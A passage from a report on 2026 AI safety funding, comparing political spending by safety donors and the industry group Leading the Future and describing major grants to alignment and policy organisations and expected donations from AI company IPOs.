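The safety donors spent more than Leading the Future, the industry group that had alarmed them. Hashim and Irwin report that the group had spent $28.4 million by October, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who lost. It had received no new donations in the latest quarter. The comparison favors the safety side because it sets one industry group against all safety groups and donors combined. Leading the Future and its affiliates also still had more than $20 million available.

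Some of the safety money also came from the AI industry. Anthropic backed Public First, which gave another $3 million to a group supporting California state senator Scott Wiener. Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, raised $11.7 million for its political action committee and lobbying arm. Individual donors included a researcher at OpenAI and another at Redwood Research. Like the researchers who signed the July letter, they took political action without leaving their technical jobs.

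Election spending also creates few lasting careers. Campaigns spend heavily on advertising and dismiss most of their staff after the vote. But if the candidates win, their offices will need advisers on AI, which may make it easier for congressional fellowships to get their fellows hired.

### Technical grants and the expected fortunes

The largest new grants of 2026 went to technical research. Coefficient Giving approved its biggest AI safety grant to date, $160 million for Resolution, an alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose work includes ways to control models that might be misaligned. It also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after first discussing it.

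Smaller organisations were expanding too. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments made in 2025 for research and fieldbuilding. If the money explanation is right, grants on this scale should raise the technical share of the field over the next few years. McAleese's second count, from September 2025, was too early to show any such rise.

At CAIP's cost per employee, the Resolution grant would fund all 500 non-technical workers in that count for two years. It will fund far fewer alignment researchers, who earn more and need expensive computing power. The number of jobs will therefore grow much more slowly than total grant funding, and a technical grant ten times the size of a policy grant may not employ ten times as many people.

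Coefficient Giving was still expanding some non-technical work. It recommended $68 million over three years for the forecasting group Epoch AI, which McAleese counted as non-technical, and hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. But it said that, across the field, there were more promising projects than people to carry them out. It hoped that some employees of frontier AI companies would leave to start new organisations, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund founders. The new organisations could work on technical research or governance.

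The foundation hurried partly because it expected other donors to arrive. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Berger thinks AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. He compared this to four or five more Gates Foundations. Most of the projected money would probably go to other causes, but even 1 percent would give AI safety $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving's broad AI total for 2025. New organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use such sums, so the foundation is spending now to prepare them.

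The new donors may change what the field can do as well as how much it can spend. Many of them will have made their fortunes at the companies that safety organisations study or try to regulate. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. If share prices collapse, donations could shrink just after nonprofits have hired staff to put the money to use.

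Pause campaigns would probably find this money harder to raise than alignment nonprofits would, because a halt to frontier AI would probably reduce the value of the shares that donors still held, and so the amount they could give. Some donors might fund a campaign anyway, as Tallinn funded CAIP while he was an investor in Anthropic.
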